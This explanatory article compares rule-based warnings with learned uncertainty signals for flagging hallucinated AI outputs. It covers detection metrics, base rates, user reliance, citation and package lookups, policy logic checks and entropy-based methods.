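# Flagging unreliable AI outputs: rule-based warnings and learned signals compared

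## What does it mean to flag an AI output as unreliable?

A flag is any mark, message or score used to warn people that an AI output may be wrong. It can be as broad as the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" or as narrow as a coloured underline beneath a single word. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call plausible output a hallucination when it is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. Developers have reduced these errors but not eliminated them, so many products also use flags to try to show people when to check.

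Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied whether flags appear on the outputs that are wrong, while researchers in human-computer interaction have studied what people do when they see a flag. The two groups use different measures, and a flag can do well on one group's measures and badly on the other's.

### The parts of a flag

Apple's *Dictate messages and documents on Mac* describes a simple example from dictation software. A person who says "flower" may get "flour" on the screen with a blue line under it, and can click the word to see alternatives. This flag has four parts. The trigger is what sets it off, in this case a sign that the sound fits more than one word. The threshold is how strong that sign must be before the flag appears. The display is the blue line. The user's response is to click the word and correct it, or to look at it and leave it alone.

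Any of these can fail while the others work. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, a 2026 study of invented figures in financial text, has a clear case of a bad trigger, which better wording on the screen would not have fixed. When the study compared its automatic detector with human judgements, six of the seven false alarms on the most overt kind of error occurred because the model had copied a correct figure from the source but written it in a form the detector did not match, like "$X million".

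How reliable a flag is depends partly on the threshold, the score above which a detector issues a warning. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested a detector of medical hallucinations by setting the threshold so that it caught a fixed share of them. As that share rose from 50% to 90%, more of the flags fell on correct answers, even though the detector's scores had not changed.

The double-check feature that Google once offered in its Gemini assistant is an example of a poor display. It searched the web for statements in an answer and coloured them. According to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, orange meant either that the search had found content likely to differ from the statement or that it had found nothing relevant, so users could not tell from the colour alone whether a claim was contradicted or just obscure. The October 2026 version of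 the help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes source links but no colours.

The response to a flag can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and never check it, or check it and miss the error. Models can also fail to act on a flag. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave models a tool that flags broken web links and let them correct their own citations. A small model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were still dead, compared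 with 0.6% for the larger GPT-5.1.

### Rules and learned signals

A rule-based cue is a flag whose trigger a person wrote down explicitly. An everyday example is the fixed disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which accompanies every output whatever its content. The link checker that Rao and colleagues built is more selective. It marks a link as probably invented if the link returns a "not found" error and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has no copy of the page. The program is 83 lines of Python, and anyone can read the rule and work out where it will go wrong. For example, it will mark a real page as probably invented if the page goes offline and the archive never saved it.

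A learned signal is a flag triggered by a score that a trained model computes. That model may be the one that produced the answer or a separate one. The blue line in Apple's dictation is probably an everyday example. Apple does not describe the mechanism, but speech recognisers generally score candidate words against each other, and "ambiguous" could naturally mean that two candidates have close scores.

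Some flags combine rules with learned signals or data. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in healthcare and medicine did not open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. If a designer used those figures to justify a warning on every medical link, the warning would still be a rule-based cue, because a person chose the trigger and wrote it down. Other flags apply a hand-set threshold to a learned score. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes interfaces that highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. This is a learned signal because the model supplies the probability, but a person has to set the threshold, which may be little more than a designer's guess.

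### The errors a flag may have to catch

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into 11 kinds, and *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors from an Arabic-language model, sorts them into 22. Five broader groups are enough for comparing flags, because each requires different evidence.

- An invented name or citation. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the chatbot's known errors. In ten commercial systems, Rao and colleagues found that between 3% and 13% of cited links had probably never existed. A lookup can often expose this kind.
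- A false relation between real things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) gives its annotators the example "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, an example in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), makes much the same trouble for a checker, since every name in the sentence belongs to something real.
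- A statement its source does not support. The answer may contradict a document the user supplied, or add something the document lacks. It can happen with the link in plain view: OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT may misread a source, misquote it or mix details from different places.
- A reasoning or arithmetic slip. Each input is right and the total or the conclusion is wrong. Logical errors made up only 1.1% of those in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, but that collection concerns factual answers, and a set of accounting tasks would presumably look different.
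- Outdated information. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats this as a separate kind of factual error. The statement was true once, so a model may have seen plenty of text that supports it.

One answer can contain several kinds of error, such as a wrong name backed by a fabricated source, so *HalluTruthQA-4K* labels stretches of text instead of whole answers. A flag on the whole answer leaves the reader to find the bad sentence. The mix of errors also affects how accurate a detector appears. Xu and colleagues' best typed detector distinguished hallucinated from sound text with 89% accuracy on their own test set, half of which was sound. Yet it often passed plain factual errors as correct, which they attributed mainly to gaps in the detector's background knowledge.

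### Measuring detection

A false alarm is a flag on a correct output, and a miss is a wrong output without a flag. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses both measures to score a hallucination detector. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags.

A detector can achieve high recall with low precision simply by flagging everything. *HalluDetect* (2025) compared three detectors on a legal chatbot. Two existing ones, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were right. They had flagged the chatbot's questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks as unsupported claims. The paper's own detector, which filtered out such remarks, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 81%.

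Precision and recall depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong output above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Good calibration does not guarantee useful flags. A model that attached "80% sure" to every answer and was right four times in five would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Confidence still matters to the user, since hedging gives some warning of a possible error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that most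 hallucination research scores only correctness and so counts a confident error the same as a hedged one.

### The same detector on a better AI

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong. For example, a detector might have 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, roughly the published accuracy of one small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It might check 1,000 statements from an AI that gets 5% of them wrong, and another 1,000 from an AI that gets 20% wrong.

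| | 5% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong and flagged | 35 | 140 |
| Correct but flagged | 95 | 80 |
| All flags | 130 | 220 |
| Precision | 27% | 64% |
| Wrong and unflagged | 15 | 60 |

With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). As the AI improves, *b* falls and more of its statements are correct, so the same detector raises more false alarms and its precision falls. The user of the better AI is still better off, with 15 unflagged errors instead of 60, but nearly three in four flagged statements are now true, and people may stop checking the flags.

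Real base rates can be far below 5%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests LLMs as checkers of scientific references, calculated that if 2% of the entries in a bibliography were wrong, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer of the bad references but had more than twice the precision (9.3% against 4.0%) because it raised far fewer false alarms. The tools ranked in the same order by precision at every base rate, since that order depends on the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate.

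*HalluPeer* (2026) shows how false alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. Experts had identified hallucinations in 20 of its 1,161 real peer reviews. A trained detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, a precision of about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, working from a prompt, caught 85% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 17 catches and three or four false alarms. Twenty cases is a small sample, and an editor who must miss nothing might still prefer the trained detector. The same arithmetic applies to inspecting buildings for damage. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calculates that if 5% of buildings are damaged, even a system that catches every case needs a false-alarm rate below 0.58% for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

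All this assumes that recall holds steady as the AI gets better, which it may not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the errors of more capable systems are harder to notice because the surrounding output is more convincing. They are writing about human readers, but a detector could have the same difficulty.

### Measuring what people do

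Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance requires accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. These terms describe behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance, because someone can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice.

A fall in over-reliance does not by itself show that a flag helped, though it is the result that studies of warnings most naturally look for. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, including 18 wrong ones. A warning then makes the user more cautious about all the answers, and acceptance drops to 60% for both kinds. Over-reliance falls by a third, to 12 wrong answers accepted, but the user now rejects 32 right answers instead of 8. Even if they find the right answer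 every time they reject a wrong one, their correct decisions fall from 74 to 56. The warning might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose.

Studies often don't measure under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance, although some of the others used measures that partly cover it. The most common measure, used in 16 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. A weakness of this measure is that people who copy a good AI without thinking will score well.

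One remedy is to record the user's answer before showing the AI's advice, then look only at cases where the two disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often users who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. General wariness tends to raise self-reliance and lower AI reliance, whereas a flag that helps people tell good advice from bad should be able to raise one without lowering the other.

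Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantify this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Let R be the best average payoff available to someone who chooses rationally, case by case, between their own answer and the AI's. Let Rᵐ be the best average payoff for someone who chooses the same way but must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and let B be the participants' actual average payoff. Then R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. A blanket warning acts most directly on the first loss. It reduces the second only if the extra caution leads people to check the AI's answers and find the errors.

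Guo and colleagues also dispute the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it judges each decision by how it turned out. Passi and colleagues quote a case in which a person who is unsure, and right 60% of the time, defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but the AI happens to be wrong. Under the standard definition, this is over-reliance, though most people would call the decision sensible.

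Nearly all of these measures come from experiments in which people accept or reject a single answer. But a page of LLM text may be mostly right, and a reader may keep its argument while discarding a date. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much the user's final text differs from the model's draft, and planting known errors to see whether people rely on the text more where it is correct.

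## What can hand-written rules detect?

A hand-written rule can catch an error only if someone foresaw that kind of error and the output can be checked against something outside the model, such as a database or a written policy. But a developer can explain exactly why the rule raised a flag, and someone else can rerun it and get the same result. Rules range from fixed disclaimers, which give no information about a particular answer, to formal logic tests, which can show that an answer contradicts a company's policy.

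### Disclaimers and topic warnings

A fixed disclaimer appears with every output, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. It has perfect recall, a false-alarm rate of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate of errors. If an AI gets 5% of its answers wrong, 5% of the disclaimers accompany wrong answers. At most, a fixed disclaimer can make people more cautious in general, and Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for that weak and mixed.

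A topic trigger is more selective. A designer lists subjects or words, such as drug names, and the product shows a warning when one of them comes up. Such warnings are useful because errors on some topics are more serious; a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong film title. But the word "dose" appears in correct answers too, and the trigger doesn't separate them from wrong ones. The warning's precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is therefore the base rate of errors within the topic.

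The fields where errors matter most don't always have the highest error rates. When Rao and colleagues tested links from three models in 32 academic fields, the largest share of links that did not open was in theology (11.4%), a field where few designers would think to put a warning. The rates also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a high failure rate in healthcare and medicine, but only 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links in that field failed, and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If a designer put a warning on every medical link because of Claude's record and then switched to Gemini, about 19 in 20 warnings would be on links that work.

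### Looking up a legal citation

A lookup takes a name or identifier from the output, such as a court case or a web link, and checks whether a record of it exists. A quotation check similarly searches the cited document for the quoted words.

Suppose an AI drafting a legal brief writes that "Obergefell v. Hodges, 576 US 644 (2015)" established a right to same-sex marriage. Free Law Project (2024), a US non-profit that publishes court opinions, runs a service that looks up such citations in a database of nearly ten million. A full check has five steps.

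1. Extract. A program scans the text for the pattern of a citation and finds "576 US 644", meaning volume 576, page 644 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions.
2. Normalise. Some writers put "US" and others "U.S.", so the program converts both to one form.
3. Query. It searches the database for that volume and page, and finds one opinion, several or none.
4. Compare. It checks the parties, court and year in the record against those in the brief.
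5. Flag. It marks the citation if there is no record or if the details differ.

Comparing the party names matters because an invented citation can use the volume and page number of a real case. A query for "Smith v. Jones, 576 U.S. 644" would find a case at that location, but the party names would not match.

A citation to a real case passes every step even if the case does not support the claim. If the brief claimed that *Obergefell* requires employers to offer paid parental leave, the volume, page, parties, court and year would all still be right. A person or a model has to read the opinion to catch the error. A citation to an overruled case would also pass. Free Law Project (2025) treats overruling as a separate problem and has tested whether AI can recognise it, using 149 Supreme Court opinions known to be overruled within a set of about 1,000.

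Real cases can also fail the lookup. LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, tested CiteCheck AI, which uses Free Law Project's database, on a brief containing some made-up citations. The tool caught the made-up citations but also flagged several cases that the reviewer knew to be real. Some of these had only a number from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and got the same "not found" message as the made-up ones. Others failed at the comparison because the brief had abbreviated a party's name, as in "U.S. Dep't of Justice".

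Better normalisation could fix the abbreviations, but it cannot supply missing records. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a lawyer without access to Westlaw cannot tell which Westlaw numbers in an opponent's filing are real. According to Free Law Project's documentation, the service also does not look up some types of citation, including statutes, law journals and back-references such as "id." and "supra".

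### Looking up scholarly references

Early chatbots often invented references, and a rule that looked up each reference would have caught many of them. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers and checked all 115 references by hand. Of these, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but had wrong details, and 7% were accurate.

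That result is now dated, and the recent evidence mostly concerns references that people have put into papers. An audit in *The Lancet* checked about 97 million biomedical references against databases. It found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), and in one of every 277 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The audit does not show that an AI wrote every fake, since commercial "paper mills" and deliberate fraud could also produce them.

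When fakes are this rare, a checker's mistakes can easily outnumber them. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) used a series of rules to check 5,514 citations from 50 surveys of AI research. If a citation had no working identifier, the program searched for its title and scored the closest match as 100 × (1 − *d*/*L*), where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. It classified citations scoring 85 or more as valid and those scoring below 50 as "phantoms".

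The program classed 939 citations, or 17%, as phantoms. But İlter attributed 737 of these to real papers whose details had become garbled when software extracted the text from PDF files. It is easy to see how this happens. If the software runs a 60-character title together with 70 characters of the next reference, the score is 100 × (1 − 70/130), or 46, although every letter of the title is correct. Only 48 citations, under 1% of the total, had no recognisable match. Even this breakdown is approximate, because İlter assigned most of the 737 by their scores (between 25 and 50). The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

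Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, show what checking by hand can add. They matched references from computing education papers to the records of the ACM, a large computing society, and flagged 1,278 whose authors did not seem to agree with the record. They discarded 450 because the program had linked the reference to the wrong publication, then examined the remaining 828:

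- 229 were correct in the published paper but garbled in the ACM's data.
- 188 were acceptable variants of the record.
- 150 were committee or working-group reports, which people cite in many different ways.
- 225 had errors in the list of authors, most often a missing name.
- 36 had typing mistakes or odd substitutes for "et al."

Only about 18% of the original flags pointed to a real error in the listed authors, and most of those were ordinary mistakes. The researchers searched repeatedly by hand and confirmed 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of the field's main US conference, up from 3 the year before.

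Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong authors to sources that nobody could trace. Some of the checkers are only partly rule-based. RefChecker, for example, first applies fixed rules and then has an LLM check suspicious references by searching the web.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
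|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Flagging references at random would have given a precision of 32%, so HalRef did no better than chance here. It is designed for papers in the layout of one conference series, which may partly explain the result. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document.

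The other four did better than chance, but their precision would fall sharply in ordinary use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated how common invented references are by taking the share of cited titles that match nothing in large databases and subtracting the share from before LLMs. Its 2025 estimate for arXiv, a preprint site, was 0.39% of references, according to Badalova and Mayr. At that rate, Hallucinator would raise about 115 false alarms for every correct flag. This figure is rough because the test counted more kinds of problem than missing titles, but it explains why Badalova and Mayr recommend the tools only for a first screening. Using a general-purpose LLM instead may not help much. The Decoder reports that in the tests behind *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

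A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, called a reference fabricated only if no such paper could be found, or if the closest match differed in at least two details, such as title and authors. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) uses a looser rule for student dissertations but sends every reference that fails to a person instead of rejecting it automatically.

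A rule that checks less of the reference raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the title of a real 2023 paper but the wrong year and three authors who had not written it. A rule that compared only titles, like the one in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, would have passed it.

Web links raise a different problem, because a site may block a program but open normally for a person. Rao and colleagues therefore did not count a "forbidden" response as a dead link, and when they tried such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. Their treatment of Reddit, which limits automated requests, made an even bigger difference. They checked a sample of Reddit links by hand and counted all Reddit links as live. These made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links, so counting them as dead would have raised its failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

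### Looking up software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An LLM that writes code can name a package that does not exist. This is more dangerous than an invented reference, because an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it, and the next person who follows the model's suggestion will install that code.

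*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names, using 16 models and 576,000 samples of code. Only about 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then compared every name with a list of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were not on the list. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten attempts, which makes them useful to attackers.

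*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that when five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, were given the same prompts, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, was 3.59%. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by questioning the model.

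The import statements caused trouble because they name modules, which can have different names from the packages that contain them. Python code that imports "yaml", for example, needs a package called PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such statements as inventions and relied on lists of packages from 2025. The revised version queried the live registries in two ways, repeated both queries at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only if all the responses agreed. Every model's invention rate fell by about a fifth.

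Because the rules were explicit, Churilov could identify what caused the false alarms. Of the 1,394 flags on Claude Haiku 4.5's output, 296 were dropped: 189 were correct import statements, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were names that no registry would accept, 11 were impossible to settle and one was a spelling variant. A learned signal's false alarms would be much harder to break down in this way. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) traced another error to leaving the modules that come with Python off the list of valid names, which raised the apparent rate of invented packages from 24.7% to 32.3%.

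*Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes that a "not found" response proves that no package has that name, but that an invented name passes as soon as an attacker registers it. The lookup then misses the attack itself, which is its most serious failure. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had a real package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The same rule would flag such a name one month and pass it the next, so a result is reproducible only if someone records the time of the check, as Churilov did for every response.

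### Checking by calculation

Rules can catch some errors without a database. A computed check recalculates a result or tests a condition that must hold. If an AI lists expenses of £120, £75 and £60 and gives the total as £265, a program can add them up and get £255. It can also check that a speed has units of distance over time, or that a contract does not end before it begins. Some invented names can also be caught by their form alone. Churilov removed 231 names without contacting a registry because they broke the registries' naming rules, for instance by containing a space.

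A failed arithmetic check shows that something is wrong but not always what. In the expenses example, the total might be wrong, or the AI might have copied an item incorrectly. The check can also pass when the data is wrong. If the AI misread £75 as £57 and added correctly, its total of £237 would not trigger a warning.

Software tests are computed checks for code. A developer supplies inputs with known correct outputs, and a program runs the AI's code on them and checks the results. Suppose the AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function will give the right result for 2023 and 2024, and it will pass unless the tests include a year such as 1900, which was not a leap year.

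### Testing answers against a written policy

The most elaborate rules express a whole policy in formal logic. One example is Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies running AI applications. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a policy consists of logical rules, variables and, optionally, custom types for those variables.

Suppose a company's policy is that staff qualify for parental leave only after 12 months of service. Written as a rule, this is "if *eligible* is true, then *months of service* is at least 12". An employee tells the company's chatbot that she has worked there for eight months, and it replies that she qualifies. The system uses an LLM to translate the exchange into the policy's variables: *months of service* = 8 and *eligible* = true. It then tests these values against the rule, finds a contradiction and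 marks the answer invalid.

If the chatbot had said that she did not qualify, the result would have been "valid", because that follows from the rule. If she had never mentioned how long she had worked there, it would have been "satisfiable", which in AWS's terms means that the answer could be true or false depending on the assumptions. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* also lists "impossible", for when the premises or the policy's own rules contradict each other. These distinctions can be more useful than a plain warning. After a "satisfiable" result, it may help to ask the employee a question, while an "impossible" result may mean that someone needs to repair the policy.

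AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. The logic may deserve that description, but a trained model does the translation before it, so the whole system combines a rule with a learned signal. The customer sets a confidence threshold for the translation, and anything below it is labeled "translation ambiguous" instead of receiving a verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. If the model confidently translated "I started last March" into the wrong number of months, the verdict could be wrong even though the logic was sound.

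AWS advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%", which is its own best-case figure, not an average. In its technical documentation, AWS is more cautious and tells customers to test the rules and the translation separately before they deploy a policy. Those tests can reveal a badly written rule, but they are less likely to reveal a missing one. For example, a policy that covers only parental leave has no rules for checking what a chatbot tells an employee about her pension.

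## What can a model's own uncertainty reveal?

A hand-written rule needs something outside the model to check an output against, such as a database or a policy. A learned signal can come from the answering model itself, so it can cover questions that have no such reference. Developers estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it computes as it writes, from how much its answers vary when it answers the same question several times, or from the confidence it states in words or numbers. Answers with low uncertainty are right more often than answers with high uncertainty, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

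### Token probability

At each step, an LLM gives every possible next token a probability and then selects one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. To compare answers of different lengths, developers often take the average log-probability:

(1/*N*) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token *N*)]

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each token's probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. An average near zero means the model gave a high probability to nearly every token it wrote.

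The same calculation gives a score for a single word. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) averaged the log-probabilities of a word's pieces, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1. Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" in three pieces, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.34, which converts to 0.71, so the word's uncertainty score is 0.29.

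These scores use only the tokens that the model selected, while entropy also includes the alternatives. For one step, entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a token's probability and the sum covers all the tokens that could have come next. If one token has almost all the probability, the entropy is close to 0. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each and 2.30 if ten tokens are equally likely.

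An average over a whole answer can hide one bad token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combined an answer's average entropy with the highest entropy of any single token in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, the combination did better than the other methods they tried that need only one answer and no access to the model's internals.

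A bigger weakness is that a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded its answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital". If it divides its probability among these openings, each gets a low probability even though they all lead to the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the three-step method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. The method develops an idea that three of them published in 2023.

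1. Sample. The model answers the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group. A language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go into one group, so "Paris" joins "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Calculate. The program takes the share *p* of answers in each group and computes −Σ *p* log *p* over the groups.

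If nine of the ten answers mean the same thing and one differs, the result is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.33. If the answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.28. Ten answers that all agree give 0, and ten that all differ give 2.30. A product with a threshold of 1 would flag the question with the four-way split but not the one with the nine-to-one split.

This version counts answers. The full version weights each answer by its probability, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

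The score describes the question more than any particular answer. If a product showed the minority answer from the nine-to-one split, the entropy would still be a low 0.33. A product that uses the score should therefore show an answer from the largest group.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. It had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording. The step that groups answers by meaning caused some false alarms. When the researchers asked a model for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The program put these in different groups, so it treated a correct answer as doubtful.

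Longer text needs extra steps, because a model asked twice for a biography may describe the person's family the first time and career the second. The researchers split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Later tests have been less favourable. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared semantic entropy with ordinary token entropy on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. These are the AUCs:

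| Task | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy was clearly better only in mathematics, where a model can word the same solution in many ways. The figures for long answers are less certain because an LLM with web search supplied the labels. The LLM agreed with a human checker in 84% of 50 cases.

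*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that token probabilities and semantic entropy miss different errors. It proposes combining them by using the token probabilities of all the answers already sampled for semantic entropy.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to read what the model writes about its confidence. A developer can ask it to add a confidence percentage to each answer, or look for hedges such as "I think". In a hybrid method called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its answer is true and measures the probability of the token "True".

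Hedges that a model adds without prompting detect wrong answers poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. One question, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" with the name Geronimo removed. About 25% of wrong answers contained a hedge (the recall), as did 11% of right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong (the precision), compared with about 44% of all answers. The AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

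When the key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, 52% of the answers were wrong. These wrong answers contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to questions that included the detail (27% against 22%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Percentages at least allow a direct test of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–89% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

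ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over individual answers, where *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.25. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses both measures for reasoning models, which write out their working before they give an answer and a confidence.

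Some recent models still report confidence far above their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering by AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers in the main condition with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. In a second condition, called "buried", it gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence and five with less. Flagging every answer below 90% would have caught only four of the 26 wrong answers and wrongly flagged one correct answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence levels.

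*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had lower (better) Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than a constant 50% confidence would score. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). Larger models may score better partly because they are right more often, since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

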